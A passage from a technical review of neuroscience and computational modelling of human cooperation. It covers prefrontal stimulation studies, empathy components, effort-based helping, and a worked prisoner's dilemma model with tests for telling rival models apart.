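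In *Brain stimulation reveals distinct motives underlying reciprocal punishment and reward*, Micheli, Negrini and colleagues (2022) preregistered a more elaborate experiment. Participants could punish greedy people and reward generous ones, sometimes at their own expense and sometimes for free. Disrupting the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex reduced costly punishment, as expected if this region restrains selfishness. But it also increased free rewards, when there was no selfish temptation to restrain, and made victims of greed punish less even when punishment was free. None of the mechanisms the team had proposed in advance explained all the results. The main analysis used 25 of the 33 participants, after excluding people who rarely punished or rewarded anyone.

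Other studies add to the inconsistency. In *Empathy Moderates the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, Brüne, Scheele and colleagues (2012) found that disrupting the right side increased costly punishment once they accounted for participants' empathy. In *Modulating Activity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Changes Punishment*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2019) used a three-player prisoner's dilemma and found that stimulating one side of the brain did not change cooperation, whichever direction the current ran. Cooperators punished defectors less under every type of stimulation, which is hard to explain if more activity simply means more restraint.

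A meta-analysis of 29 studies, *tDCS effect on prosocial behavior*, found that raising excitability increased prosocial behaviour by 0.27 standard deviations on average. Lowering it reduced such behaviour by 0.19, a borderline result (p = 0.051). These averages combine several stimulated brain regions and several games, so they could hide reversals like the one Ruff and colleagues found.

Stimulation has more consistently left people's judgements unchanged. Knoch, Gross, Micheli and their colleagues all found that it changed choices but not ratings of fairness. A model should therefore apply the effect of stimulation after the agent has judged the situation. However, Li, Liu and colleagues (2018) report in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation of the Right Lateral Prefrontal Cortex* that, in a public goods game, stimulation changed people's beliefs about what one ought to do.

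### Activity as a sign of a close decision

Stimulation can show that a region influences a choice without showing what the region computes. *Evidence accumulation, not 'self-control', explains dorsolateral prefrontal activation during normative choice* (Hutcherson and Tusche, 2022) proposes that activity in the rear part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex reflects how evidence accumulates during a choice. The model calculates this activity by adding up, over the whole decision, how far the running total of evidence is from zero. Long, difficult decisions therefore produce more activity in the model, whether the final choice is generous or selfish.

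Suppose giving costs a person 10 and brings someone else 20. If the person puts a weight of 1 on their own payoff and 0.3 on the other person's, the drift is −10 + 6 = −4, so the evidence favours keeping the money and a generous choice goes against it. If the weight on the other person's payoff rises to 0.7, the drift becomes −10 + 14 = +4, and a selfish choice goes against the evidence.

For this offer alone, the model predicts equal activity for both choices, because if the total starts midway between the thresholds, the rare choices against the evidence take as long on average as the others. The predicted difference in activity appears in the average over many offers, because people mostly choose against their usual preference when an offer is nearly balanced, and these offers take the longest to decide.

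A second offer shows the effect. It also costs 10 but brings the other person 30, so the drift is −1 at the lower weight and +11 at the higher one. The table assumes the person sees both offers equally often. Its drifts are all divided by 4 to fit the thresholds of +1 and −1 and the noise used earlier.

| Weight on the other's payoff | Drift for the two offers | Average activity, generous choices | Average activity, selfish choices |
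|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1 and −0.25 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | +1 and +2.75 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

At the lower weight, 76% of the generous choices come from the second offer, which is nearly balanced. At the higher weight, 97% of the selfish choices come from the first offer, which is now closer to balanced than the second. Generous choices therefore produce more activity than selfish ones at the lower weight and less at the higher weight.

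The two accounts predict different effects of asking people to focus on generous goals. If the region restrains selfishness, its activity should rise when people choose generously. If its activity reflects accumulation, it should fall during generous choices, because the instruction increases the weight people place on the other person and so makes those choices easier.

Hutcherson and Tusche tested this with three existing brain-scan datasets. In the two giving datasets, participants chose between a default payment for both people and a proposal that helped one person at the other's expense. In the food dataset, they chose between foods that differed in taste and health. Some participants were also asked to think about ethics, their partner's feelings or their health. The table covers only choices in which the two considerations conflicted.

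| Dataset | Participants | Activity when choosing naturally | Effect of focusing on ethics, the partner or health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving, no instructions | 51 | Higher for generous choices (p = 0.04) | Not tested |
| Giving, with instructions | 49 | Higher for generous choices (p = 0.04) | The difference shrank with a focus on ethics (p = 0.003) or the partner (p = 0.01) |
| Food, with instructions | About 113 | Higher for healthy choices (p = 0.02) | The difference shrank with a focus on health (p = 0.01) |

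As intended, instructing people to focus on their partner's feelings raised the average weight they put on the partner's payoff about fivefold and halved the weight on their own. In the first dataset, people who naturally gave relatively more weight to the other person showed a smaller increase in activity for generous choices (a correlation of −0.31).

These results count against the idea that more activity in this region means more restraint of selfishness, but they do not fully confirm the alternative. When people focused on generosity or health, activity was slightly higher for selfish and unhealthy choices, but this reversal was not significant in either dataset. When the healthier food was also the tastier one, the model predicted clearly more activity for unhealthy choices, but the data showed almost no difference. The region might also carry out a process that just takes longer when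 decisions are difficult.

Someone who thinks restraint acts as a brake could argue that participants began restraining themselves when they read the instructions, at the start of each block of ten choices. Restraint lasting the whole block would raise activity for generous and selfish choices alike, so comparing the two would not reveal it. Hutcherson and Tusche also limit their claim to the rear part of the region. In the same datasets, activity in an area further forward tracked the payoffs in line with people's current goals, and that area may help to change the weights.

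Their account also has to fit the stimulation results, which more random choices alone can't explain. If disrupting the accumulation made choices more random, acceptance of the lowest offers in Knoch and colleagues' experiment would move from 9% towards 50%, much as it did. But responders would also accept the next-lowest offer, 6 francs, less often, because they usually accepted it, and after stimulation on the right they accepted it more often. That stimulation must also have changed what people favoured, or affected a neighbouring area that influences what they favour.

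### Stimulating two areas in step

Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026), in *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, tried to change the weights by stimulating the frontal cortex together with the parietal cortex, which lies towards the top and back of the brain. The team had previously found that people whose frontal and parietal brain rhythms were more closely synchronised made more altruistic choices, mainly when they had less money than the other person. This time they applied alternating currents to both areas in step at 72 cycles per second, and compared the effect with that of a slower rhythm of 12 cycles per second and of sham stimulation.

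Each participant made 540 choices between two ways of dividing money. The analysis of altruism used only the choices, about 312 per participant, in which helping the other person cost the participant money. Participants chose generously 16% of the time with the fast rhythm, 14% with the slow rhythm and 15% with sham stimulation.

The team recruited 49 students and analysed 44, slightly fewer than the 47 they had calculated they needed. One-sided tests gave p-values of 0.032 for the fast rhythm against the slow rhythm and 0.028 against sham. The researchers had a reason to use one-sided tests, because they had predicted the direction of the effects, but two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.06. The 95% confidence intervals for both effects include zero.

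Hu and colleagues fitted models to people's choices to find out what the stimulation had changed. The fast rhythm raised the weight on the other person's payoff to 0.15, from 0.13 in both control conditions (p = 0.005 against the slow rhythm and p = 0.013 against sham). The model in which stimulation changed this weight did better than models in which it changed how consistently people chose or how much they cared about the total payoff. None of the models included a separate process for restraining self-interest, so the comparison does not rule one out.

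It is also unclear whether synchrony caused the effect. The team did not record brain activity during stimulation, and they did not test the two currents out of step, because in simulations the resulting electric fields could overlap. The fast current might have worked by changing each area separately. The effect appeared mainly when participants had less than the other person, but the difference between the two situations was not significant.

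The experiment also provides little evidence about the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the region that Knoch and colleagues stimulated. In a simulation, the electric field there was about 0.02 to 0.03 volts per metre, compared with 0.13 to 0.14 under the main electrodes. The result belongs in grade D as evidence for a "synchrony" parameter until a larger study repeats it. Even if the effect is real, it is small, at only one or two more generous choices per hundred.

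### A brake or shifting weights?

The word "inhibition" can make the competing explanations seem more different than they are. Knoch and colleagues use it for any control process that reduces the weight of self-interest in a decision, and they say that the prefrontal cortex need not suppress the areas that represent self-interest. A modeller has to be more specific, because adding a separate mechanism to suppress self-interest and changing the weights require different code and can fail in different ways.

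A brake lets the agent choose with its ordinary, perhaps selfish, weights and then sometimes vetoes the result. If p is the probability of a generous choice without the brake, and b is the probability that the brake stops a selfish one and replaces it with a generous one, then

P(generous) = p + (1 − p) × b

In the alternative model, a goal or context cue changes the weights before or during accumulation, and the agent carries out the resulting choice with no later check.

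The two designs can behave identically under normal conditions. When the offer costs the agent 10 and brings the other 20, on the same scale as before, an agent with a weight of 0.3 on the other's payoff gives 12% of the time. Adding a brake that works 60% of the time raises this to 65%. An agent with no brake but a weight of 0.56 also gives 65% of the time. The table shows what happens when time or attention runs short.

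| Condition | Agent with a brake | Agent with shifting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 65% | 65% |
| Too little time: thresholds halve, and any brake acts too late | 27% | 58% |
| Less attention: the brake works only 20% of the time, or both weights halve | 30% | 58% |
| Forgotten goal: the weight on the other returns to 0.3 | No change | 12% |

An agent that restrains itself with a brake becomes much less generous when it is short of time or attention, because its underlying choice is selfish. For an agent with shifting weights, time pressure mainly makes choices more random, so generosity moves towards 50% from either side. Distraction makes this second agent more selfish if it loses track of the other person's payoff, and more generous if it loses track of its own.

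The pooled experiments found no general fall in cooperation under time pressure, which fits shifting weights better than a slow brake on selfishness. The evidence is not decisive, because a brake that takes half a second could easily act within a ten-second limit. Shorter limits would test this better, as long as participants had already understood the offer.

Response times can also help distinguish a veto from shifting weights. If a veto takes extra time, the choices it produces should be slow even when people are concentrating on being generous. If the weights shift instead, concentrating on generosity should make generous choices faster, and the few selfish choices should be the slow ones. An experimenter could compare the two models by fitting them to choices and response times in one condition and testing how well they predict both in another.

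Shifting weights are a better starting point than a brake for a model of people, because they account for Hutcherson and Tusche's main result and the effects of context on giving without an additional component. Adding a brake is justified only if it improves predictions for new data. The claim that the lateral prefrontal cortex specifically restrains selfishness belongs in grade D, though there is better evidence that stimulating the region can affect social choices.

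The designer of an artificial agent may still want a veto for practical reasons. A veto can rule out particular acts, such as taking the last of a shared resource, whereas giving more weight to others' interests only makes those acts less likely. The veto must work reliably when the agent has little time or computing power, and it must detect the forbidden act in unfamiliar situations. If it fails, an agent whose weights still favour itself will do what the veto was supposed to prevent. The designer can reduce this danger by also giving the agent suitable weights and keeping the veto for the few acts that should never occur.

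## Modelling empathy: feeling, understanding and caring

In the models so far, the weight on another person's payoff is a number estimated from choices. Empathy is the usual explanation for a positive weight, but psychologists use that word for three things. Affective empathy is sharing another person's feeling, as when someone winces at a friend's burn. Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person feels or thinks, and it overlaps with theory of mind (inferring what another agent believes, wants or will do). Empathic concern is wanting another person to be better off. A con artist can understand a victim very well without caring about them, and a nurse can care about a patient without sharing their pain.

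Understanding, concern and sharing belong in different parts of a model. Understanding lets the agent predict what the other will do and how much an outcome is worth to them. Concern is the weight the agent gives to that worth, written w_other or λ. Sharing changes the agent's own payoff, because seeing someone suffer is unpleasant. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) tested short-sighted agents in a simulated prisoner's dilemma. Agents that learned to predict each other but had a λ of 0 never cooperated with each other, while agents with the same predictive machinery and a λ of 0.6 cooperated with each other in 95% of rounds.

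### What brain damage separates

If the components are separate in people, brain damage should sometimes impair one and spare another. In *Two systems for empathy*, Shamay-Tsoory, Aharon-Peretz and Perry compared 11 people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, eight with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus (further to the side), 11 with damage outside the frontal lobes and 34 healthy people. The ventromedial patients scored lower on questions about taking other people's perspective and did worse on stories about what one person thinks another knows. The inferior frontal patients had trouble recognising emotions from photographs of eyes. The researchers concluded that ventromedial damage impairs cognitive empathy and inferior frontal damage impairs emotional empathy.

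The evidence for the first conclusion is stronger than for the second. The questionnaire measure of emotional empathy averaged concern for others with personal distress, the anxiety people feel in tense situations. The groups did not differ reliably in concern alone (p = 0.08), and the inferior frontal patients had the highest average, 6.3 on a scale from −14 to 14, compared with 6.0 among healthy people. Naming an emotion from a photograph also seems closer to understanding a feeling than to sharing it. Most of the patients had head injuries, which can cause damage that does not show on a scan.

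*Intersections and Divergences Between Empathizing and Mentalizing* interprets ventromedial damage differently, taking lesion studies to suggest that the region is necessary for affective empathy but not for cognitive empathy. The disagreement is partly about terminology. The patients in those studies struggled to work out what someone felt, for example when that person made an ironic remark. Working this out can be called cognitive because it is an inference, or affective because the inference is about a feeling. A modeller should therefore look at what the task required rather than how it was labelled.

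Psychiatric conditions seem to be a second source of evidence. *Neuroscience, Empathy, and Violent Crime in an Incarcerated Population* associates psychopathy with impaired affective and intact cognitive empathy, and autism with the reverse. But Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, cite research in which psychopathic offenders showed little empathy spontaneously but more when encouraged to. They may be able to empathise but have little motivation to do so.

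Sharing other people's feelings and understanding their perspective may both contribute to generosity. Anita Tusche and colleagues scanned people deciding how much to give to various charities. Activity in the anterior insula was linked to donations that came from empathy, and activity in the temporoparietal junction to donations that came from perspective taking. Era, Fusaro and Gallo (2017), in *Decoding the Charitable Brain*, accept the distinction but warn that the method detects features that differ between conditions and tends to miss those they share. It could therefore make two overlapping processes look more separate than they are.

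### Does concern produce altruism?

The psychologist Daniel Batson proposed that empathic concern makes another person's welfare a goal in its own right. *Why people hesitate to help* (Wijaya, Oba and colleagues, 2023) describes this empathy–altruism hypothesis as the basis of most recent research on the subject. The main alternative is that people help to end their own distress at watching someone suffer.

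Leaving also makes it stop, so the two explanations predict different behaviour when leaving is easy. Suppose helping costs the helper c and benefits the other person by G. The helper gives that benefit a weight of w, feels distress D while watching, and would still feel a share r of it after leaving. Helping is better than leaving if

w × G + r × D > c

With c = 5, G = 10 and D = 8, someone with w = 0 helps if escape is hard (r = 1, so 8 > 5) and leaves if it is easy (r = 0). Someone with w = 0.6 helps in both cases, because 6 > 5 even without any distress.

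Batson and colleagues tested this in 1981 with 44 female students, who watched a woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks. Some students expected to see only the first two of ten rounds, and others expected to see all ten. To vary concern, the researchers described Elaine's values and interests as either similar to the student's or different. After two rounds, each student could offer to take Elaine's place. The table shows how many offered.

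| | Easy escape | Hard escape |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seems different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seems similar | 91% | 82% |

As Batson predicted, ease of escape mattered only when Elaine seemed different. Each group had only 11 students, though, so 18% is two people.

The result has other possible explanations. One is that concerned people may expect to go on thinking about the victim after they leave, which would keep r high even when escape is physically easy. With w = 0 and r = 0.7, the person still helps, because 5.6 > 5.

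Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. In their experiment, people who believed a drug had made their mood temporarily unchangeable helped less, even if they felt concern. Batson's group then told people that they would soon have another chance to improve their mood. That prospect should have made helping less attractive if they were helping only to feel better, but people who felt concern helped just as much.

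In 1997 Cialdini's group proposed that people help those with whom they feel at one, so they are partly helping themselves. The researchers asked students to imagine a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative in need. The students' sense of oneness with that person predicted their willingness to help, and once the analysis accounted for oneness, concern added little to the prediction. However, the students only imagined these decisions, and Batson's group reported new experiments in which a sense of merging with the other person did not explain the effect of concern on helping. The Elaine experiment can't settle this point, because making Elaine seem similar to the participants could increase both concern and oneness.

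A model can predict choices without settling whether people help out of concern, a sense of oneness with the other person, or a wish to relieve their own distress. Concern and oneness can both be represented by a positive weight, w, on the other person's welfare, though with oneness this weight should fall steeply from relatives to strangers. Relief from distress needs a separate term, because it makes helping depend on whether the agent can look away from the other's suffering.

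Concern also doesn't always lead to help. Wijaya and colleagues gave students scenarios about people in trouble, followed by reasons not to help, such as the presence of other people or the belief that the person was to blame. Average concern was above 3 on a scale from 1 to 4, but the average likelihood of helping was near the midpoint. Because the scenarios were hypothetical and came with reasons not to help, the results are a poor guide to how often people help in everyday life. But they show that a model needs to include the drawbacks of helping and the excuses for not helping, as well as the weight.

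### Whose pain matters

Empathy depends on how the other person has behaved. In 2006 Tania Singer and colleagues had 16 men and 16 women play an economic game with two actors, one who played fairly and one who played unfairly. Participants then lay in a scanner while the actors received painful stimulation. *Cooperative and Competitive Contextual Effects on Social Cognitive and Empathic Neural Responses* (Lee, Ahn and colleagues, 2018) summarises the result as a weaker response to the unfair player's pain in regions associated with empathy, including the anterior insula. The reduction was clear only in men, who also showed more activity in a reward region, especially if they wanted revenge. This is weak evidence for a general difference between men and women, because the study tested only 16 people of each sex and physical pain was the only form of punishment.

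Group membership has a similar effect. Grit Hein, Singer and colleagues (2010) studied 16 male football fans, who watched a supporter of their own team or a rival team receive painful shocks. They could reduce the other man's pain by accepting some themselves. Participants whose anterior insula responded more to the pain of a fellow supporter were more likely to help him. When the man in pain supported the rival team, activity in the participant's nucleus accumbens, a region often active when people receive rewards, predicted that he would refuse to help. With only 16 participants, these predictors belong in grade D.

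The bias itself has broader support. Lee and colleagues cite several studies in which people responded more strongly to the pain of members of their own group or race. In their own experiment, 16 men played a puzzle game in which they cooperated with one person or competed against another while pictures of people in pain appeared on the screen. The men responded more strongly to the pictures in both conditions than when they played alone, but their responses did not differ substantially between cooperation and competition. The experiment did not directly test Singer's finding, because the pictures did not show the pain of someone who had treated the participant badly.

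These biases can change through learning. In a 2016 study by Hein and colleagues, receiving help from a member of another group increased participants' empathic brain response to a different member of that group. *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* reports that people's empathy for pain rose or fell depending on whether they had watched others react with more or less empathy.

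### Is empathy too biased to guide cooperation?

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks empathy is a poor moral guide because it works like a spotlight, picking out one person and leaving everyone else in the dark. We feel more empathy for people who are close, familiar or attractive, and it hardly increases with the number of people in need, so one child with a name and a face can attract more help than a thousand described by a statistic. In an experiment that Batson and colleagues published in 1995, people who had imagined the feelings of a seriously ill girl were more likely to move her up a waiting list, ahead of children who needed treatment more.

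*The Effect of High-Definition Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* contrasts Bloom's view with that of Jamil Zaki, who regards empathy as a moral force that can motivate people to help. Zaki also argues that people partly choose when to empathise, so a narrow focus reflects their goals and habits, and they can learn to widen it. Experiments by Scheffer and colleagues fit the idea that empathy involves choice. Participants could either concentrate on the feelings of a child refugee in a photograph or describe the child's appearance. They chose the feelings only 42% of the time and rated that option as more effortful.

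Bloom mainly criticises sharing other people's feelings, and recommends a more detached compassion instead. This suggests modelling concern without shared feeling, but such a model could still be biased, since concern for one person was enough to produce unfairness in the waiting-list experiment. Zaki replies that people can widen their empathy, but they may not usually do so, and a model fitted to their behaviour will reproduce what they usually do.

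A numerical weight at least avoids human donors' insensitivity to the number of people helped. If the weight λ applies to the sum of everyone's payoffs, helping a thousand people counts a thousand times as much as helping one. To simulate human donors, a modeller would have to make the total grow more slowly than the number of people.

### Learning what benefits someone else

A person who wants to help must often find out how. Lockwood, Apps and colleagues (2016), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy*, studied this with a task in which people learned by trial and error which symbols earned money. Depending on the round, the money went to themselves, to another person or to nobody. A standard learning model updates the estimated value of a symbol after each outcome:

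new estimate = old estimate + η × (outcome − old estimate)

The learning rate η is the share of the surprise that enters the new estimate. An estimate that starts at 0 reaches 0.83 after five rewards of 1 in a row if η is 0.3, and 0.67 if η is 0.2.

People learned more slowly for others than for themselves, and more empathic people learned faster for others. In *Ageing is associated with disrupted reinforcement learning*, young adults learned no faster for another person than when nobody benefited. Older adults learned about as fast for another person as for themselves, partly because their learning for themselves had slowed.

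A high learning rate does not always indicate more care, because a lower rate averages over more outcomes, which can work better when they are noisy. *Increased Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activity in Adolescence Benefits Prosocial Reinforcement Learning* found that people with more cognitive empathy earned more for others but had lower learning rates when doing so, the opposite of the 2016 result for learning rates. A modeller should also fit a version in which η is the same for everyone's rewards but the agent values another person's reward less. Such an agent learns which symbol is better just as quickly but chooses it less consistently, which can look like slow learning.

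### Working for someone else

In most economic games, helping costs money, so a selfish choice could mean that a person cares little about the recipient or that they value money highly. Effort tasks separate the two by making the cost physical. Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, let participants rest for one credit or squeeze a handle for two to ten credits. The credits went either to the participant or to an anonymous stranger. The model that best explained the choices was

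value of working = R − K × E²

R is the reward, E is the effort and K is how strongly effort reduces the reward's value. Each person has one K for their own rewards and another for the stranger's, say 0.1 and 0.25. Working for six credits at effort level 2 is then worth 5.6 when the credits go to oneself and 5 when they go to the stranger, both well above the value of resting. At level 5, these values fall to 3.5 and −0.25, so the person works only for themselves. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reports the same widening gap in a task where the effort was clicking boxes on a screen.

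K can be translated into the caring weight. An agent that works for a stranger bears the effort itself, so the value is λR − (1 − λ)cE², where c is how unpleasant it finds effort. When it works for itself, the value is (1 − λ)(R − cE²). Dividing each expression by the weight on R gives

K_other / K_self = (1 − λ) / λ

If K is twice as large for the stranger, λ is one third. The caring weight also predicts less consistent choices for the stranger, because λ scales down the whole difference between working and resting. Lockwood and colleagues found lower consistency in all their groups. A stricter test would be to check whether consistency falls by the same factor as K rises, as it should if only λ differs.

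The weight depends on what is at stake. Massaccesi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Pain to Others Motivates Effortful Prosocial Behavior*, replaced money with electric shocks. Fifty participants could accept six shocks or squeeze a handle to reduce the number, with the shocks going either to themselves or to a stranger. They were about as willing to work for the stranger as for themselves, and squeezed about as hard. In the formula above, this corresponds to a λ of about one half.

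The finding does not show that people are selfless about pain, because participants may have worked partly to spare themselves the discomfort of knowing that a stranger was being hurt. The experiment had no easy-escape condition to test this. Massaccesi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people became selfish when they had to accept pain themselves to earn money for someone else. A model that covers both money and harm therefore needs a separate weight for each.

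Effort can also make people less generous afterwards. In the first experiment of *Effort Expenditure Reduces Prosocial Decision‐Making* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), 28 people either worked for 10 yuan by pressing a key rapidly or received it for nothing. They then accepted or refused proposals to donate part of it. They refused more often after working, mainly when the donation was large. Fitting an evidence accumulation model to their choices suggested that, after working, they accumulated evidence faster and needed less of it to decide.

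### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

Lockwood and colleagues gave their effort task to 25 patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, 15 patients with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. The ventromedial patients earned 27% fewer credits for the stranger than the healthy people, and 24% fewer than the other patients. Their earnings for themselves did not differ reliably from either group's. Their K for the stranger's rewards was about twice that of the other patients, while their K for their own rewards was almost the same. The researchers had checked the fitting method by simulating choices from known parameter values and then estimating those values from the choices. The correlations between true and recovered values were about 0.85.

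A lower λ would explain the rise in K. If K for the stranger rises from twice to four times K for oneself, λ falls from one third to one fifth. But a lower λ should also have made the patients' choices for the stranger less consistent, and the study found no reliable sign of this. With so few patients, it could easily have missed such an effect.

The patients also followed through less often when they had chosen to work for the stranger. They squeezed hard enough 87% of the time, compared with 95% when they had chosen to work for themselves. Healthy people succeeded about 97% of the time in both cases. The patients' success when working for themselves shows that they were strong enough. A model that ends with the decision to help would miss these failures, so it also needs to include how much effort the agent then puts in.

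Scheffer and colleagues found no comparable loss in the willingness to empathise. Their 13 patients with ventromedial damage chose to focus on a refugee's feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for patients with other damage and 37% for healthy people. Lockwood's study tested different patients, and Scheffer's could detect only fairly large differences. Still, the two results together suggest that someone may be willing to consider another person's feelings without being willing to work for that person.

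Within this region, damage near the midline was associated with less willingness to help, and damage further to the side with relatively more, so it would be a mistake to treat the region as a single "caring" module. Twenty-five cases is a large sample for such a rare injury but a small one for comparing subregions, so this comparison belongs in grade D.

### Choosing what to represent

Which component a model needs depends on the behaviour it should reproduce.

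| Behaviour | Component | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating only with likely cooperators | Understanding | Probabilities of the other's actions |
| Giving the kind of help that the other wants | Understanding and concern | Estimate of the other's payoff, and the weight on it |
| Helping at a cost when leaving is easy | Concern | w_other or λ |
| Helping only when unable to look away | Sharing | A cost to the agent while it sees suffering |

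For most models of cooperation, understanding other people's feelings and caring about those people are enough. Sharing their feelings is worth adding if the model should explain avoidance, such as crossing the street to escape a beggar. In an artificial agent, sharing feelings could do harm, because the agent could reduce its own distress by ignoring people in need.

The modeller must also decide whether concern is the same for everyone. A fixed weight is simple, but a partner who never returns the help can exploit it. The evidence on people favours a weight that varies with the recipient:

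w_other = baseline + conduct + group

The conduct term reflects how the recipient has treated others, as in Singer's experiment and in the effect of merit on giving. The group term reflects whether the recipient belongs to the agent's own group, and even a small one can have a large effect. The earlier offer costs the agent 10 and brings the other person 20. If the agent's own payoff has a weight of 1, and w_other is 0.6 for insiders and 0.4 for outsiders, the drifts are +2 and −2. On the scale used before, the agent helps insiders 73% of the time and outsiders 27%.

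A simulation of a human population needs the group term, because without it the simulated people would be too fair. The designer of an artificial agent will usually want to keep the conduct term, which protects against exploitation, and set the group term to zero. An agent that learns its weights from human choices will acquire both terms unless the designer separates them. The conduct term can also bring group bias back. If outsiders receive less help at first, they will give less in return, and their record will appear to justify helping them less. The designer can check for bias by changing only the recipient's group, keeping payoffs and past behaviour the same, and seeing whether the agent's choices change. The designer can also let agents from two groups interact for many rounds and see whether a gap opens between the groups.

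## Combining the parts: a worked model and its tests

An agent that cooperates as people do needs a belief about what its partner will do, a weight on the partner's payoff and a rule for turning values into choices. These parts can each look sensible and still produce the wrong behaviour when combined. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 is enough to show this.

### A fixed caring weight

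Let p be the agent's belief that its partner will cooperate. The expected payoffs are then:

| | For the agent | For the partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3p | 5 − 2p |
| **Defect** | 1 + 4p | 1 − p |

Compared with defecting, cooperating costs the agent 1 + p and brings the partner 4 − p. With a caring weight of λ, the value of cooperating instead of defecting is

V = λ(4 − p) − (1 − λ)(1 + p) = 5λ − (1 + p)

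The agent therefore cooperates when λ is at least (1 + p)/5, a threshold that Albarracin and colleagues also derive. The threshold rises from 0.2 at p = 0 to 0.4 at p = 1, the two values found earlier. The more the agent trusts its partner, the more it must care about the partner to cooperate, which is the reverse of conditional cooperation. This is because the agent gains more by exploiting a trusted partner, and its help benefits that partner less (3 units, compared with 4 for a defector).

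This reversal depends on the payoffs. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by T − R against a cooperator and by P − S against a defector, here 2 and 1. If T, R, P and S are 4, 3, 2 and 0, the losses are 1 and 2, and the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25 as trust rises. A fixed caring weight then produces conditional cooperation without any repair, so a modeller who tested only that game would miss the fault.

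### Two repairs

One repair is to let context raise caring, for instance by setting λ = 0.1 + 0.4p. The value of cooperating becomes 5(0.1 + 0.4p) − (1 + p) = p − 0.5, so the agent cooperates once p reaches 0.5. The slope of λ has to be above 0.2 because the threshold for λ rises by 0.2 as p goes from 0 to 1. Bas and colleagues' results give this repair some support, since their participants put more weight on the payoff of a partner who had behaved well.

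The other repair is inequity aversion. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.6, cooperating is worth 3p − 2.5(1 − p), because a lone cooperator gets 0 and loses 2.5 for ending 5 units behind. Defecting is worth 2p + (1 − p), because a lone defector gets 5 and loses 3 for ending 5 units ahead. The difference is 4.5p − 3.5, so the agent cooperates once p reaches about 0.78.

The agent can turn these values into choices by using V as the drift in an evidence accumulation model with thresholds at +1 and −1 and the same noise as before. Its probability of cooperating is then 1/(1 + e^(−2V)).

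| Belief that the partner will cooperate | Fixed caring (λ = 0.6) | Caring that rises with trust | Inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 27% | Under 1% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 50% | 8% |
| 0.75 | 92% | 62% | 44% |
| 1 | 88% | 73% | 88% |

### Trials on which the rivals disagree

In the bottom row, the agent with fixed caring and the inequity-averse agent behave identically. Against a sure cooperator, V is 5λ − 2 for the first and 5β − 2 for the second, so both have a threshold of 0.4. Changing the payoffs doesn't separate them, because the general formulas, R − T + λ(T − S) and R − T + β(T − S), have the same form. We therefore can't use data from trusted partners to distinguish the two mechanisms. Such data also contain no information about α, because nobody who faces a sure cooperator can end up behind.

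Testing with doubtful partners does distinguish fixed caring from the two repairs. An experimenter can vary p with the methods already described for labels. If cooperation rises with p, a fixed caring weight cannot fully explain cooperation in this game.

It is harder to separate the two repairs from each other. In this game, an inequity-averse agent makes exactly the same choices as a caring agent with

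λ = βp − α(1 − p)

For α = 0.5 and β = 0.6, this is λ = −0.5 + 1.1p. The first repair was λ = 0.1 + 0.4p. Both are linear in p, so the two repairs are the same formula with different parameters. The prisoner's dilemma can count against inequity aversion only if a player puts a positive weight on the payoff of a partner who is certain to defect, which would require a negative α.

A better test separates trust from being ahead of or behind the partner. Suppose participants know how their partner behaved in an earlier game and make a choice the partner cannot respond to. In both choices below, giving costs the participant 1 and brings the partner 3.

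| Choice | Fixed caring (λ = 0.6) | Caring that rises with trust | Inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted partner: give up 3 each for 2 (self) and 6 (partner) | 94% | 88% | Under 1% |
| Distrusted partner: give up 5 (self) and 1 (partner) for 4 each | 94% | 23% | 94% |

People may combine the two mechanisms, for example by disliking inequality more when the partner deserves better. Their choices would then fall between the columns' predictions, so the modeller should add a combined model to the comparison.

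A modeller can easily detect a bad design before recruiting anyone by simulating every rival model on the planned trials. If the predicted choices overlap, the experiment cannot separate the models. In the simulations of Albarracin and colleagues, for example, pairs of agents that valued each other's losses defected together in 100% of rounds, and pairs of merely selfish agents did so in 99.9%, so nobody could use those choices to tell spite from indifference.

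### Parameter recovery

Even when the right model is among the candidates, it may not be possible to estimate its parameters reliably from the data. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes Contributing to Responses* describes a four-step check: estimate parameters from real participants, simulate choices with those values, fit the model to the simulated choices, and compare the new estimates with the values used in the simulation. Before an experiment, the modeller can start from plausible invented values instead.

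In the worked model, recovery can fail in several ways. If the experimenter never measures beliefs, different pairs of p and λ can give the same V. For example, an agent with λ = 0.5 and p = 1 has V = 0.5, and so does an agent with λ = 0.4 and p = 0.5. The fitting program will return one of many equally good pairs, and may return a different one from a different starting guess. Paying participants for accurate predictions of their partner's choice provides a separate measure of p.

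α and β can also trade off. If every partner has an 80% chance of cooperating, an agent with α = 0.5 and β = 0.6 makes the same choices as one with α = 0.9 and β = 0.7. A plot of the recovered values would show them strung out along a line, with high estimates of α paired with high estimates of β. Adding ultimatum game offers fixes this, because only α affects whether a responder rejects a low one.

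A third trade-off is between the noise and the weights on the two players' payoffs. Albarracin and colleagues confirmed that multiplying both weights by the same number has exactly the same effect as making choices more consistent by that factor. A modeller must therefore fix one of w_self, w_other and the noise parameter before fitting the other two.

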